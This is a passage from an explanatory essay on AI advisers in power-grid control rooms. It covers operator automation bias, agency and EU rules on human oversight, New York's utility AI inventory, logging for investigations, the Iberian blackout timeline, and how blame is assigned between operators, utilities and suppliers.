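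NERC also recognised that operators can come to approve recommendations out of habit. Suppose a tool makes 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, one in 200 is bad, and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes 80 minutes a shift, and the operator will find a bad one about once every five shifts, after nearly seven hours of checking good advice. On a busy day the checks are easy to skip, and skipping them usually has no consequences.

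A record of approvals does not show whether operators checked the recommendations first, but the time they took might. If a proper check takes two minutes and most approvals come within three seconds of the recommendation appearing, operators are skipping the check in most cases. A utility could also require approval only for actions with serious consequences, so that operators have time to check each one.

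In the white paper's survey of 47 respondents, 30 per cent (about 14 people) reported a ban on public AI tools. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the industry, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than two fifths. A ban may have more to do with confidentiality than with the quality of the tools' answers, because pasting a network diagram into a public chatbot passes protected information to an outside company. A utility that forbids this might still run a private tool.

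The respondents were split over whether they would notice if an AI tool gave them a bad answer. The doubters may be more realistic, since the volunteers who used the software in the simulated chemical plant did not seem to notice that they understood less than those who worked without it. A utility can test this by putting bad recommendations into simulator training and counting how many its operators catch.

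Some grid managers nevertheless favor real-time advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that manages most of the Texas grid, presents machine-learning recommendations as a way to help operators decide faster in critical moments. Operators have the least time to check a recommendation in those moments.

### Nine agencies on AI in control systems

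In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It is voluntary guidance for companies that run infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

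The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The agencies see a place for language models mainly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and expect other kinds of machine learning to be used closer to the equipment.

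The advice is less clear about a language model that only prepares information for a decision. If a model condenses 300 alarms into five lines and omits the one that matters, the operator still makes the safety decision, but bases it on an incomplete summary. The agencies warn that false information can lead decision-makers into unsafe conditions, so a cautious utility would treat such a summary as part of the decision.

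The agencies advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may add delays to processes with strict timing. They also note that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. This is a reason to keep AI from controlling equipment, but it also means that an operator who is supposed to step in may do so too late.

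| Use of AI | The agencies' position |
|---|---|
| Language model makes a safety decision | Almost certainly should not happen |
| AI controls equipment | Limit this without a human in the loop; set points at which a person can intervene |
| AI recommends actions to operators | A suitable use, if staff can interpret and check the output |
| AI performs badly or fails | Return to conventional automation or manual control |

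CISA and the other agencies suggest training staff to check an AI tool's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also want companies to compare the tool's false positives with how often real faults occur. A supplier who quotes only overall accuracy leaves out this comparison, which matters most when faults are rare.

Another warning is that a company usually has to gather readings from many sites in one place to train a model, and an attacker who steals them can plan a more precise attack. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years. Pressure and flow readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer.

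This conflicts with the argument for pooling neighbours' readings in a state estimator. Part of the agencies' answer is to prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in. This also enforces limits on what the AI system may do, because software with no route into the control network cannot open a breaker, whatever its instructions or faults. It does not protect data that have left the network. For training, a company can reduce that risk by sending summaries, but a state estimator needs the actual readings.

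A company may also have AI in its control systems without having chosen to permit it, because suppliers now build it into some devices. The agencies advise companies to demand details about the AI in their contracts, to keep the ability to turn AI features off, and to have suppliers report any sign that a product can give improper advice.

### The EU's rules for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include oil pipelines, or railways and air traffic, which have separate EU safety legislation.

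A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that shuts a valve when water pressure gets too high clearly fits. A tool like GridOptions is harder to classify. It recommends substation layouts a day ahead, and an operator reviews them, so one bad suggestion would rarely endanger anyone. But it is meant to prevent overloads, which can cause blackouts. Its supplier and user could reasonably disagree about whether the strict rules apply.

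If they do apply, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the Act, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

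The Act's requirement of authority matters because competent, trained operators may lack it. At Entergy in 2025, such operators had a model result that contradicted their instructions, but almost no right to act on it. A European utility that disciplined operators for pressing the stop button it gave them would have trouble arguing that they had the authority the Act requires.

However, the Act does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the risk and the setting, and the ability to intervene may be enough. A system that acts unless an operator vetoes it could therefore comply, provided the operator can follow what it is doing. NERC's "final input" principle is stricter but has no legal force.

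These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment that year postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category. Systems already in use by then generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a tool early could avoid the duties for years, although frequent updates might make that hard.

### New York asks what its utilities use

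On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes it as an audit. According to *AI in the Power Sector*, a Utility Dive collection that includes Walton's story, the order gave utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. The order also required them to disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols.

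The commissioners listed concerns about invented answers, bias, lack of transparency, privacy, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", the risk that a system fails when conditions change. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must file updates twice a year and state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. It calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the United States.

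Most of the AI uses that utilities and regulators have named so far are outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. Other utilities use it to predict outages and electricity use, and National Grid has a system that looks for spare capacity to connect large customers. None of these systems is used to advise operators on which breaker to open. Some can still affect operators' work, because a poor demand forecast may leave them with too few generators available at the start of the day.

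The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The nine agencies use nearly the same words, taken from federal law, but focus on machine learning and language models. Read literally, the definition would also cover a conventional program that predicts overloads from the laws of physics. Utilities with the same software may therefore file longer or shorter lists depending on how broadly they read the definition, which could make the inventories hard to compare.

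The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. This should show which utilities have no policy, but it is less likely to show whether operators follow the policies that exist, since staff can accept recommendations without making the careful checks their utility requires. The twice-yearly reports would be more useful if they included how many recommendations each control-room tool made, how many of these the operators accepted, and how many turned out to be wrong.

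### Reconstructing what the software did

Many utilities might be unable to supply those figures. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, its actions or the reasons for them. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible because Entergy and MISO still disagree about whether a conventional simulation finished on the afternoon when it led to a blackout in New Orleans.

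The expert's statement contains three problems, and the easiest to solve is recording the data the software used. In the earlier example, a faulty meter raised the predicted flow on a line rated at 400 MW from 460 to 520 MW. After an unnecessary blackout, an investigator would need the original reading that the software used. If the utility keeps only corrected data, the file will show 460 MW, and the recommendation to cut 300 MW of load will look like a software fault.

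The nine agencies advise companies to log inputs, outputs and times, and to give each AI system an identity in the log separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an AI system's breaker command might appear under the name of the operator who was logged in.

Explaining why the software gave its advice is much harder. The agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology. If the utility has kept the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun it with the meter corrected to 460 MW and see whether the recommendation changes. The result would only partly explain the advice, but it may be all the utility needs to fix the problem.

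Language models complicate such tests because developers usually build some randomness into them, so rerunning a question may not reproduce the answer the operator saw. The utility therefore has to save the original answer, and an investigator might rerun the question 100 times to learn whether that answer was typical.

The log also has to show an investigator what was on the operator's screen, how long it was there, what the operator did and the reason for any refusal. Operators could select a reason in a few seconds from a short list, such as "conflicts with another reading" or "crew at the substation". This would also provide evidence of their reasons, which NESO's skip rate does not.

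The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough if investigators request the logs quickly, but it may be too short if someone recognises a fault only later. Official investigations of large blackouts can take most of a year.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The investigation of the Iberian blackout took about 11 months. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, assembled an expert panel, which published its factual findings in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026. The panel found more than one cause. Voltage rose too high, power plants disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The investigation did not blame AI, but it shows how much time operators can have to act and when it becomes too late.

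Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it in one place raises the voltage. A shunt reactor, a large coil connected to the grid, absorbs reactive power and brings the voltage down. As a rough guide:

change in voltage (%) ≈ 100 × reactive power absorbed ÷ short-circuit capacity

Short-circuit capacity measures how strongly the rest of the grid holds the voltage at a given point. If a reactor absorbs 150 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) at a substation with a short-circuit capacity of 10,000 megavolt-amperes, the voltage falls by about 1.5 per cent, or 6 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid. Losing a power plant that had been absorbing 150 Mvar there raises the voltage by about as much.

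Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, switched their shunt reactors by hand. This is workable when voltage changes slowly. If voltage rises by one kilovolt a minute and an operator needs three minutes to notice, decide and act, it will have risen by three kilovolts, which one reactor can more than offset.

Many of Spain's solar and wind plants did not respond automatically to the voltage either, because they ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power under the Spanish rules then in force. Conventional plants were supposed to regulate the voltage. According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to do this, but one became unavailable the evening before and the company did not replace it.

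In the half hour before the collapse, the operators dealt with two oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across a grid. They reduced exports to France, connected more lines within Spain and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link to France. These steps calmed the oscillations but also helped raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. The operators also asked for another conventional plant, but it could not start in time.

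The end came much faster:

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 p.m. | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of about 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of about 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
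| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The collapse is complete |

The longest pause was the 19 seconds after the first loss. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the trip, connect it with the rising voltage, choose reactors and switch them. The pilots at Überlingen had 36 seconds, but they only had to fly a single manoeuvre and had been instructed which one. Asking an operator to approve a recommendation during those 19 seconds would have been a formality at best.

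But the collapse does not show that automatic action is generally safer, because the plants that disconnected also did so automatically. Automatic load shedding started as planned when the frequency fell in the last seconds, but it could not prevent the collapse. Cutting load can make high voltage worse, because the lines then carry less power. Like the relay on the Sammis–Star line in 2003, these devices had no information about the whole grid.

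The investigators recommended more automation, with shunt reactors that switch automatically and solar and wind plants that regulate voltage continuously. Neither change requires AI, and in both cases the equipment responds to a local measurement with a small, fixed action that lowers the voltage when it is high.

Predictive software might have been more useful earlier, during the half hour of oscillations. It could have calculated that each remedy would leave less room for a further rise in voltage, and suggested connecting reactors at the same time as applying the remedy. The operators had minutes to consider such advice, and they would have been right to want the final say, because the remedies involved trade-offs between two dangers and an agreement with France.

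Any such adviser would have lacked some data, as the investigators did. The panel had incomplete records of when and why many generators disconnected. Shortly before the collapse, net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 MW. Small generators such as rooftop solar panels may have switched off, or customers may have used more power, but too few of these generators have meters that the grid company can read to tell which. Plant owners held much of the other missing evidence and had an interest in the inquiry's outcome. A model trained on the available records could learn the wrong explanation for some of the disconnections.

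### Approval or permission in advance

An automatic reactor still acts with human permission, but engineers and managers give that permission months before the event. Whether this is better than approval on the day depends on the time available and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that:

- *p* is the share of alarms that signal a real danger
- *h* is the chance that an operator approves in time when the danger is real
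- *c* is the chance that an operator stops an unnecessary action
- *L* is the loss if nobody acts on a real danger
- *W* is the harm from an unnecessary action

If the action itself always works, automatic action does less harm on average when:

*p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *W*

The left side is the expected loss from operators who respond too late or refuse good advice. The right side is the harm they prevent by refusing bad advice. With invented figures, in units of the harm from an unnecessary action:

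| | Switching a reactor, seconds to act | Cutting a district's power, 20 minutes to act |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real (*p*) | 10% | 30% |
| Operator approves in time (*h*) | 0% | 95% |
| Operator stops an unnecessary action (*c*) | 90% | 80% |
| Loss if nobody acts (*L*) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss from late or wrong refusals | 100 | 0.30 |
| Expected harm prevented by approval | 0.81 | 0.56 |
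| Better arrangement | Automatic | Approval |

The reactor should switch automatically even though nine in ten of its alarms are false, because an unnecessary switch does little harm. For the district, operator approval is only slightly better. If operators acted in time on only 80 per cent of real dangers, the left side would rise to 1.2 and automatic action would be better.

An operator who approves every action out of habit stops no unnecessary ones, so *c* is zero and approval prevents no harm but can cause delay. A utility that relies on human approval therefore has to know whether its operators ever refuse, and whether they are right when they do.

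The formula leaves out much of the case for approval. It depends on figures that nobody knows for a rare emergency, and it assumes that the designers foresaw the situation. An operator may know that a hospital in the district is running on its last generator, or that a crew is working on the line. Operators can also use evidence that an attacker has not falsified, for example by phoning the substation.

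Speed is one reason to give permission in advance. Engineers can also test a fixed rule on thousands of simulated emergencies and argue about it when nobody is under pressure, and neighbouring utilities can agree to it. An operator who has to black out part of a city may hesitate too long.

These advantages depend on knowing what the device will do. TCAS could take precedence over controllers partly because its task was narrow and its logic fixed. The same argument applies to automatic reactors and load shedding, but much less to an AI system that chooses from a wide range of actions, because testing covers only a small part of what it might do and a new version may behave differently. US nuclear rules similarly let a machine block a dangerous demand for power but require a person to approve an emergency departure from the licence.

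One way to combine the two is to separate planning from action. An AI tool could analyze the coming hours and propose settings for the automatic devices, such as the voltage at which each reactor should switch. An operator would have time to compare the proposal with the current settings before approving it. The devices would then respond to a voltage rise within seconds, following fixed rules. Fixed outer limits would reduce the damage from a bad setting that the operator missed.

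### Who takes the blame

An operator who decides whether to follow advice also has to think about how the decision will look afterwards. The possible outcomes are not equally visible:

| | The advice was good | The advice was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | Customers lose power, and nobody sees the cascade that did not happen | The log shows that the operator approved the mistake |
| Operator refused it | The log shows that the operator ignored a correct warning | Nothing happens, and few people notice |

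The operator can be blamed in three of these cases and gets little credit in the fourth. How operators respond depends on their employer. They will tend to wait if managers investigate every unnecessary power cut, but they will learn to accept the software's advice if managers compare every accident with it, since "I followed the system" is easier to defend than a personal judgement that proved wrong. An audit trail can increase the pressure to accept advice because it records every refusal.

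In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people may hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that human had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

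Three Mile Island is one of Elish's cases. The operators did cut back the cooling, but other people were responsible for the misleading light and the operators' poor training. The Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986 is perhaps a clearer example, since blaming the operators drew attention away from the control rods. Elish's concept should not excuse everyone who works with a machine, because some operators, like Chernobyl's staff, could have stopped the test.

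Whether it is fair to blame an operator seems to depend on whether they had time to check the advice, the information needed to check it, and the authority to refuse it. An operator who approves a recommendation in the last 19 seconds of a collapse does not have time to check it. CISA and its partners rightly write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but this does not specify which humans. A manager who set a ten-second limit for approval is at least as responsible as the operator who clicked.

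Companies can also absorb blame or pass it on. After the Iberian blackout, the Spanish government faulted both Red Eléctrica's planning and plants that had failed to control voltage. Red Eléctrica and the generating companies blamed each other. An AI adviser would add its supplier to such a dispute, and the supplier might hold the only copy of the model.

The nine agencies advise companies to agree on roles and responsibilities with their suppliers in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. A contract can decide which company pays, but it does little for an operator who faces dismissal or the loss of a licence and had no part in negotiating it. The protection from lawsuits that the Task Force proposed after the 2003 blackout would help more, but it covered only operators who cut load under approved guidelines. Operators need similar protection when they refuse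 software's advice for a sensible reason or follow it after a proper check.

A revised European directive on product liability will make suppliers easier to sue. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that its product was defective if it does not. But the directive covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A utility that loses money by following bad advice will still have to rely on its contract and on what it can prove from its logs.
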